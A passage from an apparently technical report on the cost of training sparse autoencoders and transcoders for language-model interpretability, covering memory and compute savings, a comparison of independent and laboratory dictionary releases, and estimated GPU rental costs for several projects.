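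The saving for a whole project depends on how much of its compute goes to the language model. Dense training of one dictionary with 131,072 latents takes a little under half as many FLOPs per token as a full forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B, so a sixfold reduction in the dictionary's compute would reduce the total by only about a quarter. For a dictionary with a million latents, the same reduction would cut the total by almost two-thirds.

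The kernels also save memory because they require fewer matrices as wide as the dictionary. The pre-activations remain, and Gao and colleagues found that they made up much of the memory in use.

### Sending each activation to a small expert

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to shrink the encoder's forward pass as well. A Switch SAE divides its latents among N small SAEs, called experts. A router, which is a small extra layer, scores the experts for each activation and sends the activation only to the one with the highest score. An extra term in the loss encourages the router to use all the experts equally. Training then takes about

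12dM / N

operations per token, because the other experts do nothing.

The team trained Switch SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small for about 820 million tokens. With K at 32, the Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. In practice, the speedup may be smaller than the reduction in computation. For example, the hobbyists who divided a dictionary for GPT-2 small into 32 groups processed activations about 11 times as fast as before.

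Switch SAEs do worse than TopK SAEs with the same number of latents. Each activation reaches only one expert, so experts have to learn their own copies of concepts that several of them need. In the Switch SAEs that Mudide and colleagues examined, between 5% and 10% of latents had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. The effect on explained variance depends heavily on the site:

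| Model, layer and site | TopK | Switch, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 84.6% | 80.3% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 78.2% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 96.1% | 95.5% |

The loss is small on the residual stream, but at the other two sites it is about as large as the gain from two doublings of width in the replay experiments. A group that wants SAEs at all three sites would therefore do better to use Switch SAEs only for the residual stream. Mudide and colleagues didn't test steering or circuit analysis, and they note that duplicated latents could complicate both.

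Switch SAEs are also a poor choice for a group short of memory. They reduce working memory, because each token has pre-activations for only one expert, but the group must still store every expert's weights, gradients and optimiser values. A Switch SAE needs more latents than a TopK SAE to reach the same error, so its weights, gradients and optimiser values together take more memory. Mudide and colleagues expect the method to be most useful on large clusters, where each expert can have its own GPU.

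### Using fewer bits

Lower precision reduces memory use. chanind-goodfire compared eleven combinations of precision for weights, arithmetic and optimiser values on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The main tests trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens.

Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 did no measurable harm, and using 8-bit numbers for the matrix multiplications did not seem to matter either. The optimiser values were more sensitive to reduced precision. On SAEBench's sparse probing test, 8-bit optimiser values lowered the score on Gemma by 0.003, less than the 0.008 difference between two runs with identical settings. 4-bit values lowered the scores on both models by more than chance would explain.

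The training data excluded tokens with unusually large activations, such as the first token of a sequence. In a harsher test on these tokens, 8-bit optimiser values made the reconstruction error 23 times as large on Gemma. Stochastic rounding removed most of this increase. Ordinary rounding always chooses the nearest available number, so it can erase a tiny change to a running average. Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between the two nearest numbers, with the closer one more likely, which preserves small changes on average.

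The table gives the error on Gemma's first tokens relative to full precision. The memory and timings are for a million latents on Gemma 2 2B and exclude the language model.

| Weights | Optimiser values | Peak memory | Seconds per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | does not fit | – | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 54.4 GiB | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 | 23.5 |
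| 16-bit | 8-bit, stochastic rounding | 45.5 GiB | 0.81 | 2.1 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 77.3 GiB | 0.99 | 24.4 |

Among the recipes that fit, the 4-bit one needs the most memory because the software expands all the compressed values to 32 bits during each update.

The large errors are probably less serious than they look, because Google DeepMind and the *Llama Scope* team both left the special token at the start of each text out of their training data, so their dictionaries weren't built for it either. The problem could matter more for chat models, whose conversations contain special tokens throughout. The loss is smaller on ordinary text, where dictionaries trained with 8-bit optimiser values explained 80.6% of the variance, compared with 81.5% at full precision. That difference is about half the gain from doubling the width from 64,000 to 128,000 latents in the replay experiments, so it could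 cancel much of the benefit of the extra width that low precision makes possible.

Storing optimiser values in 8 bits can cause problems for JumpReLU SAEs. With the same settings, a dictionary had about 17 active latents per token at full precision and 70 at 8-bit. Rounding had erased most of the updates to the thresholds, and the training loss did not show this. Keeping only the thresholds' optimiser values at full precision largely fixed the problem, although this result comes from a single short run.

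Low precision also makes training faster. For a dictionary with 262,144 latents, storing weights in 16 bits and optimiser values in 8 bits reduced memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and made each step 1.4 times as fast. Recomputation saves more memory by processing the latents in blocks and computing the widest matrices again when the backward pass needs them, instead of keeping them. With 524,288 latents, this halved memory but made each step take about 1.4 times as long.

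With both methods, chanind-goodfire trained a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on one H100 that also held Gemma 2 2B. Memory use peaked at 56.5 GiB. This shows that a dictionary of that width fits on the card, but its quality is unknown because the run lasted only 200 steps and the quality tests stopped at half that width.

It would also be slow to train. Each step processed 4,096 tokens in 0.78 seconds. At that speed, training on the 16 billion tokens that Google DeepMind used for its million-latent dictionaries would take 35 days.

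The 8-bit optimiser values may not have been necessary. By the same measurements, 16-bit values would have added 9 GiB, for a total of about 65 GiB, which still fits on the card. A group with that much memory could use 16-bit values and avoid most of the risk.

Llama 3.1 8B is a harder case because its activation vectors are longer. With 16-bit weights, 8-bit optimiser values and recomputation, a million latents would need about 67 GiB, and the language model would bring the total to 82 GiB, just over the limit. Training from stored activations would avoid this problem, and smaller batches might too.

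These savings take some engineering. At first, all eleven recipes ran out of memory at the same width. A few small quantities kept at 32 bits made the software convert its widest matrix to 32 bits too. Fixing this roughly halved the memory in use.

### Starting from existing dictionaries

Developers usually release a base model, trained only to predict text, alongside a chat model made by training the base model further. The two models' activations are similar, so a dictionary for one is a good starting point for the other. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the corresponding base dictionary and trained it further on chat data, including the chat models' own responses. They report faster convergence but don't say how many tokens this saved.

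Some groups may not need any further training. In Google DeepMind's first suite, inserting dictionaries trained on the base model into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B did little harm to its predictions, only slightly more than inserting dictionaries trained on the chat version. The base dictionaries explained less variance, so they may miss details specific to chat.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations as well, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity to train fewer dictionaries in *Group-SAE*. They measured the angle between different layers' activations, grouped the most similar layers and trained one SAE per group on a billion tokens, drawing each activation from a random layer in the group. The table gives the combined compute for harvesting and training.

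| Model | Layers | Groups | One SAE per layer | One SAE per group | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.3 × 10^18 FLOPs | 0.8 × 10^18 FLOPs | 43% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.7 × 10^18 FLOPs | 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPs | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.5 × 10^18 FLOPs | 5.8 × 10^18 FLOPs | 54% |

The last layer was too different from the others to share a dictionary, so it needed its own. If the group counts exclude that dictionary, the savings fall to about 35–50%.

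Sharing dictionaries across layers reduced explained variance by about 1.5 percentage points, while automated interpretability scores hardly changed. Ghilardi and colleagues also trained a smaller SAE for every layer with the same total compute, which is a fairer comparison. Explained variance was then 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than with shared dictionaries, and the language model's predictions suffered more. Dividing the layers into equal-sized groups worked nearly as well as grouping them by the measured angles, and better on one measure for the smallest model.

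Shared dictionaries should also halve the number of latents to label, which could save more money than the training itself. But all the tests used the residual stream of models with at most a billion parameters. Nobody has shown that attention or MLP outputs, which make up two-thirds of the sites in a full suite, are similar enough to share a dictionary.

A less drastic option is to train a dictionary for one layer and use its weights to initialize the dictionary for another. Ghilardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of transfer succeeded to both later and earlier layers. They don't give a figure for the saving, but they report that reconstruction gets worse as the layers get further apart.

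### Dictionaries that span layers

Cross-layer transcoders need far more memory than single-layer ones because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. For a model with 32 layers, d of 4,096 and 32,768 latents per layer, single-layer transcoders need 128 GiB in total for weights, gradients and optimiser values at full precision. A cross-layer transcoder needs 1,120 GiB, which would fill fifteen 80-gigabyte cards before counting working memory. Sparse kernels limit the arithmetic but don't shrink the decoder, so McDougall and colleagues had to split it across many chips. They also shortened training by starting from latents in their finished single-layer dictionaries, leaving out those that repeated an earlier layer's.

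### Which savings combine

Most methods that save memory combine well because they reduce different parts of it. Low precision reduces the bytes per parameter, recomputation reduces the working memory, and tensor parallelism divides the parameters and working memory among several GPUs. Together they could help a group train dictionaries for a whole model, as well as widen a single dictionary.

One dictionary of 32,768 latents for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers makes 1,048,576 latents in total. With 16-bit weights and gradients and 8-bit optimiser values, the dictionaries would need 48 GiB. They can train in turn and share about 2 GiB of working memory, and the language model brings the total to about 65 GiB. One H100 could therefore train a dictionary for every layer's residual stream in a single pass over the text, if the activation buffers were kept in the server's main memory. Nobody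 seems to have published such a run.

Combining methods that reduce arithmetic helps less. When a group trains one dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the language model accounts for over two-thirds of the compute, so sparse kernels and Switch SAEs together could save less than a third. They are worth combining only for very wide dictionaries or for many dictionaries that share a forward pass.

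Combining a shared dictionary with 8-bit optimiser values could also cause problems, because activation sizes differ between layers and the 8-bit values did worst on unusually large activations. Rescaling each layer's activations to a common size might prevent this, but it needs testing.

The evidence is strongest for sparse kernels and tensor parallelism, which OpenAI used on GPT-4, and for starting from existing weights, which Google DeepMind used on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The *Llama Scope* team trained its whole suite at 16-bit precision on a model with 8 billion parameters. The evidence for 8-bit optimiser values covers only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the evidence for shared dictionaries only those with up to one billion. Switch SAEs have hardly been tested beyond GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. A group that wants to use any of these last three methods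 on a larger model should first train a few dictionaries with and without it and compare them.

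## What independent groups have trained, compared with lab releases

Groups outside the large laboratories have, in separate projects, covered every layer of an open model, trained dictionaries on as many tokens as Google DeepMind used, and worked on larger models than any in Google's suites. No single project has combined wide dictionaries, long training and full coverage of a large model. *Llama Scope* comes closest, but it doesn't report how many tokens were used for training, and its team had more support than most university groups.

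### EleutherAI

EleutherAI trains its dictionaries with sparsify, its open-source library. The library generates activations on the fly and follows OpenAI's recipe for TopK SAEs, according to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*. It sets the number of latents based on the length of the activation vectors, and the learning rate based on the number of latents, so a group can start training without first searching for good values. Users can override either value, but can't set it separately for each site.

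The library uses data parallelism by default. EleutherAI calls this "very memory inefficient" and, for training on many layers, recommends placing the SAEs for different layers on different GPUs instead. This requires the number of layers to be a multiple of the number of GPUs.

The documentation includes a command that trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on a machine with eight GPUs, with two SAEs on each GPU. The command loads the language model at 8-bit precision and splits each batch in half to save memory. EleutherAI says this needs at most 48 gigabytes per GPU. That is plausible even for SAEs with 131,072 latents, the usual width in its releases. Two SAEs of that width take 32 GiB for weights, gradients and optimiser values at full precision, and the language model takes about 8 GiB, which leaves a few gigabytes for everything else.

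EleutherAI's dictionaries for 8-billion-parameter Llama models are less complete than the software allows. The earliest set, *sae llama 3 8b 32x*, covers the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, and EleutherAI gives no token count for it. Its successor, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, uses a public sample of about 8.5 billion tokens and has 17 dictionaries, for the embeddings, the odd-numbered layers up to 29, and layer 24. Only the layer 24 dictionary finished training. The others are checkpoints from step 7,000 of a run that EleutherAI planned to continue, and it had not replaced them ten months after the upload.

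The compute required doesn't obviously explain this on its own. Training all 17 dictionaries on 8.5 billion tokens takes about 10^21 FLOPs, including a shared forward pass through the language model. That is about 730 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, or four days on eight of them. Older GPUs would take several times as long, and a small organisation may have had other uses for them. Hosting isn't an obstacle either, since each dictionary in EleutherAI's repository is 4.3 gigabytes.

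For Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI fully trained sparse autoencoders at a few sites. *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* has dictionaries of 131,072 latents for the MLPs of layers 23 and 29. *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* doubles the width and adds the residual stream at the same two layers. EleutherAI trained all six dictionaries on the same 8.5 billion tokens.

The wider dictionaries also use MultiTopK, a loss from OpenAI that trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. A group that would otherwise train five dictionaries for each site, as Google DeepMind did on average for Gemma Scope, could train one. If the quality holds up, this saves more than most engineering methods for making a single run cheaper.

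EleutherAI researchers Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) have since argued for transcoders over SAEs in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They released a set of skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B. Skip transcoders add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to the predicted output. A grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for the three researchers, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing.

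### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* covers all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and a transcoder for its MLP. The team trained each of these 128 positions at two widths, 32,768 and 131,072 latents. The resulting 256 dictionaries have 21 million latents and 172 billion parameters in total. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope had about 220 billion parameters, counting each combination of model, site and width once, so the two suites are close in size. However, Google DeepMind trained each combination at several sparsity levels, while the *Llama Scope* team used only one.

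The paper reports neither the number of training tokens nor the GPU-hours, so the training compute can only be estimated. Training all 256 dictionaries on one billion tokens each would take about 1.0 × 10^21 FLOPs, or about 12 days on eight A100s at 40% utilisation. Training them on eight billion tokens each, the amount Google DeepMind used for dictionaries of 131,000 latents, would take about three months on the same hardware.

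Running the language model adds very little compute if all the dictionaries share one forward pass, but the dictionaries would not all fit in the memory of eight GPUs at once. If each dictionary runs its own full pass instead, the language model takes three and a half times as much compute as training the dictionaries, and a billion tokens take almost eight weeks instead of 12 days.

*Llama Scope* comes from researchers at Fudan University and state-backed research institutes in Shanghai. One A100 is enough to train any single dictionary in the suite, but training all 256 in a reasonable time takes a cluster and people to keep it running. *Llama Scope* is therefore good evidence that a comprehensive suite doesn't require a frontier AI company, but weaker evidence that an ordinary university group could produce one.

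### What a few GPUs can do

Papers that list their hardware are a better guide to what such a group can manage. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), researchers trained 90 SAEs on two A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. They trained 30 for each of three models, on about 500 million tokens per SAE:

| Model | Training time for 30 SAEs | Peak memory | Disk space for the weights |
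|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 hours | 20 GB | 8.7 GB |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37 hours | 30 GB | 7.7 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60 hours | 70 GB | 13.2 GB |

The whole set took less than five days. The file sizes suggest about 16,000 latents per SAE if the researchers saved the weights at 32-bit precision, or twice as many at 16-bit. For Gemma 2 9B, each SAE took two hours on average. At that rate, training one SAE for each of the model's 126 sites would take ten and a half days on the same two cards. The suite would have only one sparsity level, and each SAE's training would be short.

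A group can also train wider dictionaries if it needs only a few. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a study of how to control a model's manner of responding, trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each used 500 million tokens and was trained on a single H200, a GPU with the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory. According to the formulas for harvesting and training, the SAE for layer 8 of the Llama model should take less than four hours at 40% utilisation. The study used these SAEs only to help interpret directions found by another method, so training an SAE was a minor part of the project.

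*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders of 131,072 latents for the MLP in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained them on 32 H200s, with four passes over 10 billion tokens. This takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOPs, or a week on those GPUs at 40% utilisation. That is about a seventh of the compute for all of Gemma Scope, but it covers only one site per layer, one width and one sparsity level.

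### Releases from startups and individuals

Goodfire released one SAE for each of two large models, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The SAEs built on earlier work with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Goodfire had a commercial reason for this work, because it offers access to such tools through its API, Ember.

Some smaller releases cover every layer. Aquinlabs' *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* has 16 dictionaries, one for each layer of Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model, with 32,768 latents each. The full release is about 8 GiB.

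For *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a single uploader trained a dictionary of 40,960 latents for each of the 64 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, as part of a project to make the model generate text faster. Each dictionary was trained on 110 million tokens of code. If all the layers shared one forward pass, training the whole suite would take 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, or about 16 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The real run probably took longer, but the estimate explains how one person could train dictionaries for every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model.

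The low cost comes from a small and narrow training set. The uploader trained on 50 million tokens, then on another 60 million, and the extra training made the dictionaries worse at reconstructing the model's written reasoning. By the uploader's measure, using the reconstructions reduced performance on this text by 8.5% with the earlier checkpoints and 16% with the final ones. The suite may work well for its purpose, but it is a poor substitute for dictionaries trained on general text.

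*olmo 3 7b think saes* makes further savings. It covers four layers of Olmo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, with dictionaries of up to about 164,000 latents. Each layer's training data contains about 20 million activations, or roughly 120 per latent in the widest dictionaries. That is a tenth of what dictionaries needed in the replay experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. If Olmo is similar, a narrower dictionary would have made better use of the same data.

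### The laboratories' suites

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues covered five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. For each model, the release contains:

- SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents
- transcoders for every layer at the same two widths, with and without a skip connection
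- extra SAEs and transcoders at four layers, with more widths and sparsity levels, including residual stream SAEs with about a million latents
- crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of those four layers together, with about 65,000 to a million latents

The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders. Everything in the list has a second version, fine-tuned for the chat version of the same model. The licence allows anyone to use and modify the weights if they credit Google.

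The five models have 188 layers in total. The SAEs and transcoders that cover every layer account for more than 7,500 sets of weights, counting both sparsity levels and the chat versions. Among the extras, a crosscoder with a million latents on the 27B model has about 20 billion parameters if its latents are spread evenly over the four layers. That is slightly more than the 17 dictionaries in EleutherAI's second Llama 3 set combined.

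Google's figure of over one trillion trained parameters seems to cover only the base models' SAEs, with each combination of model, layer, site and width counted once. Counted that way, the specifications give 1.03 trillion parameters for the SAEs that cover every layer of the base models, half of them for the 27B model. Adding one transcoder per layer and width brings the total to 1.4 trillion. Including both sparsity levels, both kinds of transcoder and the chat versions brings it to about seven trillion.

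Team size explains little of the difference from independent work. The paper has six authors, and McDougall did most of the project, according to its list of contributions. He adapted training code that colleagues had written for earlier work, and he could run it on Google's hardware. An outside researcher with the same skills would have to find code and hardware elsewhere.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* covers more models but fewer sites, with 544 SAEs for the residual stream of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models of up to 35 billion parameters. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and these also have SAEs with 131,072 latents. Counting each combination of layer and width once, the release's SAEs have 156 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than *Llama Scope*'s. The report's description of the training doesn't include the token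 count or hardware.

Anthropic and OpenAI trained the widest dictionaries in their 2024 single-layer studies of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Both models are closed, so outsiders can't read the activations they would need to use the dictionaries.

### The releases side by side

The parameter totals in the table below count each combination of model, site and width once. They exclude additional sparsity levels, chat versions of the same dictionary and dictionaries that span layers. A dash marks a missing figure.

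| Release and model | Layers and sites | Latents per SAE | Tokens per SAE | SAE parameters | Stored activations | Hardware | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, Llama 3 8B, second set | 16 layers and the embeddings, residual stream | 131,072 | 8.5 billion for layer 24, fewer for the rest | 18 billion | None | 8 GPUs with 48 GB each (example for 16 layers) | Open |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 8B, both sets | 2 layers, residual stream and MLP | 131,072 and 262,144 | 8.5 billion | 11 billion | None | – | Open |
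| *Llama Scope*, Llama 3.1 8B | 32 layers, three sites and transcoders | 32,768 and 131,072 | Not published | 172 billion | None | One A100 is enough for an SAE | Open |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Llama 3.1 8B | 32 layers, transcoders | 131,072 | 10 billion, four times | 34 billion | – | 32 H200s | – |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 1 layer of each | – | – | – | – | – | Open |
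| Aquinlabs, Llama 3.2 1B | 16 layers, one site | 32,768 | – | 2 billion | – | – | Open |
| *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* | 64 layers, one site | 40,960 | 110 million | 27 billion | – | – | Open |
| *olmo 3 7b think saes*, recommended SAEs | 4 layers, residual stream | 131,072 and 163,840 | 20 million different activations | 5 billion | 0.7 TB | – | Open |
| *Qwen-Scope*, seven models | Every layer, residual stream | 32,768 to 131,072 | – | 156 billion | – | – | Open |
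| Gemma Scope, mainly Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer, three sites | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion | 220 billion | 20 PiB | TPUs | Open |
| Gemma Scope 2, five Gemma 3 models | Every layer, three sites and transcoders | 16,000 to 1 million | Not published | 1.4 trillion | 110 PB | TPUs | Open |
| Anthropic (2024), Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 layer, residual stream | 34 million | – | Not public | – | – | Closed |
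| OpenAI (2024), GPT-4 | 1 layer, residual stream | 16 million | 40 billion | Not public | – | – | Closed |

### Measuring the gap

Independent groups are furthest behind in total parameters. Gemma Scope 2 has about eight times as many as *Llama Scope*, or about 40 times as many if you count every sparsity level, transcoder variant and chat version. Most other independent groups are much further behind. For example, the suite for Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of Gemma Scope 2's 1.4 trillion. But *Llama Scope* is slightly larger than *Qwen-Scope* by this measure, so the gap is with Google DeepMind, not with every large company.

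The developers of the closed models haven't published the length of their models' activations, so the sizes of their dictionaries have to be estimated. If Claude 3 Sonnet's activations were only as long as Llama 3.1 8B's, Anthropic's widest dictionary would have about 280 billion parameters, more than *Llama Scope*'s 256 dictionaries combined. That is probably an underestimate. OpenAI's widest dictionary would have at least 137 billion parameters on the same assumption.

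Independent groups that train only a few dictionaries have matched some lab releases in tokens per dictionary. EleutherAI's finished dictionaries used 8.5 billion tokens, slightly more than the eight billion Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes training on 10 billion tokens for SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers drew the text from each model's original training data, which avoided the mismatch between dictionary and model training data that groups face when a model's data is private. OpenAI used far more, training one dictionary on 40 billion new tokens.

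Many of the smaller projects stop at 500 million tokens or fewer. Judging by the replay experiments, stopping at 500 million reduces accuracy somewhat, but probably not much. The loss should be larger at 110 million and larger still with only 20 million distinct activations. Dictionaries trained on so little text are also unlikely to contain many rare concepts.

*Llama Scope* matches the coverage of lab releases for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It has dictionaries at the same four positions in every layer as *Gemma Scope 2*, and it covers more positions per layer than *Qwen-Scope*. A researcher tracing a circuit through the model will find a dictionary at each step.

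Gemma Scope 2 covers a whole model family, so a researcher can follow the same behaviour through five sizes of model and compare each base model with its chat version. *Llama Scope* covers one base model, from 2024. Covering a new model means repeating most of the work, because each dictionary is fitted to the activations of one model. The suite for Qwen3.8-27B suggests that individuals can keep up with new releases, but only by using one site per layer and training briefly.

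Independent groups have caught up with the large laboratories' open releases in base model size, and Goodfire has passed them. Its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers a model more than twice the size of the largest Gemma 3, and the company has also collected activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed the sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so it is unknown how these models compare with them.

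However, the size of the base model is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to train a dictionary. That depends on the length of the activation vectors, which *Qwen-Scope* lists as 2,048 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This is half the length for Llama 3.1 8B and the same as for Qwen3-1.7B. For a given width and number of tokens, training a dictionary therefore takes no more compute on the 35-billion-parameter model than on the 1.7-billion-parameter one, though running the language model takes more.

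Qwen3.8-27B-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 both include SAEs for every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, but they differ greatly in scale. At one sparsity level, Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 3 27B have 19 times as many parameters as the Qwen SAEs. If each was trained on eight billion tokens, as most SAEs in the original Gemma Scope were, they also used 73 times as many tokens, and training them took about 1,400 times as much compute.

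## What a research group would pay

At late-2026 rental prices, a group can train six small SAEs for a few dollars. Covering every site of a 9-billion-parameter model with wide dictionaries costs between $18,000 and $98,000 in GPU time, and repeating Gemma Scope costs between $135,000 and $720,000. Nobody seems to have published the cost of a whole suite, so these figures come from the formulas for training and harvesting. The ranges are wide because GPU-hour prices differ between sellers by a factor of two or more, and the amount of work a group gets out of an hour differs by about as much.

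### The price of a GPU-hour

Rental prices for Nvidia H100s vary. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The large cloud companies charge more. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the consultancy IntuitionLabs updated in October 2026, lists hourly prices per GPU from $1.49 at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure, with Amazon's reserved eight-GPU machines at $5.97.

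The estimates below use $3 as a middling price and $6 as the price at a large cloud company.

Prices have moved a lot, and price trackers show different trends. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100 falling from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But longer contracts became more expensive in the last few months of that period. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* shows one-year contracts rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026) reports a 35% rise in H100 rents since January, using a different data company's figures. Customers with old contracts may face a larger jump. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that some customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original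 rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

A small group may also struggle to find GPUs at the quoted price. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s, rented by the hour without a commitment, as sold out from February to April 2026. Reserving capacity avoids the search but requires payment up front, which can be awkward for a university that pays its bills in arrears. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* states that Amazon charges the whole fee at booking.

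SAE suites don't need many GPUs close together, which is an advantage in this market. Lieberum and colleagues list at most 16 chips for a single run, and different dictionaries can train on unconnected machines. In December 2026, TradingCenter's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reported Elon Musk's remark that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and for work that doesn't depend on a fast network, while large, well-connected clusters were becoming more expensive. This is one buyer's impression, but if it is right, even a group repeating Gemma Scope would be in the cheaper part of the market.

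Newer chips may be better value. SemiAnalysis put the rental price of Nvidia's B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026, and the chip's peak speed is more than twice the H100's. The advantage may not have lasted, because figures in Asianet Newsable show B200 rental prices rising by 120% between January and October. A faster chip also has to be supplied with activations more quickly, so a group could find it harder to keep it fully used.

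### How much work an hour buys

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOPs an hour. Training one of Gemma Scope's 131,072-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on eight billion tokens therefore takes 31 GPU-hours and costs $94 at $3 an hour, excluding harvesting. At 15% utilisation, it takes 84 GPU-hours and costs $250.

The lower rate is probably closer to what a small group would achieve at first. Google DeepMind's engineers reached about 51% of peak on their own chips, but they had optimised each training step and built a system to supply it with data. Goodfire's short test with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B handled 4,096 tokens in 0.78 seconds on an H100, or about 15% of peak if we count the arithmetic for every latent. Other researchers trained 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B in 60 hours on two A800s. If the 30 SAEs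 shared one set of activations, those cards ran at between 11% and 22% of peak.

At the same utilisation, a group that copied Google DeepMind's 32-bit training would pay twice the amounts given here. The H100's peak speed in TF32, the format it normally uses to multiply 32-bit numbers quickly, is half its 16-bit peak. *Llama Scope* used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, so the 16-bit price is a fair basis for planning.

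### Four projects

The table applies these prices to four projects, all at 16-bit precision. Two of them have a smaller version, with 65,536 latents and a billion tokens per dictionary, which is about enough for general work on common concepts.

| Project | GPU-hours at 40% | Cost at $3 an hour | GPU-hours at 15% | Cost at $3 an hour | Cost at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six narrow SAEs, Gemma 2 2B | 0.7 | $2 | 1.8 | $5 | $11 |
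| Five sparsity levels at one layer, Llama 3.1 8B | 220 | $650 | 580 | $1,700 | $3,500 |
| Smaller version | 16 | $48 | 43 | $130 | $260 |
| Every layer and site, Gemma 2 9B | 6,100 | $18,000 | 16,300 | $49,000 | $98,000 |
| Smaller version | 510 | $1,500 | 1,350 | $4,100 | $8,100 |
| Repeat of Gemma Scope | 45,000 | $135,000 | 120,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 |

**Six narrow SAEs.** This is the only project in the table with a published price. In a comment on his team's blog post announcing SAEBench, Adam Karvonen wrote that a training run often costs around a dollar. In reply to a question, he described such a run as six SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents and a different sparsity level, trained on 200 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. The price includes generating the activations.

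The formulas give a little more. Training the six dictionaries takes 5.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, and running the language model up to its middle layer takes 4.1 × 10^17. Together they take 40 minutes on an H100 at 40% utilisation, which costs $2 at $3 an hour or 98 cents at Vast.ai's price. Karvonen's figure is therefore about right for someone with efficient code and a cheap GPU. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that anyone running many such experiments should save the activations first. By the same arithmetic, that would reduce the cost of each further run to about $1.10 at $3 an hour.

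Training a suite for Gemma 2 9B takes about 11,000 times as much compute as the one-dollar run. The suite needs 21 times as many dictionaries, and each is eight times as wide, trains on 40 times as many tokens and handles activations about 1.6 times as long.

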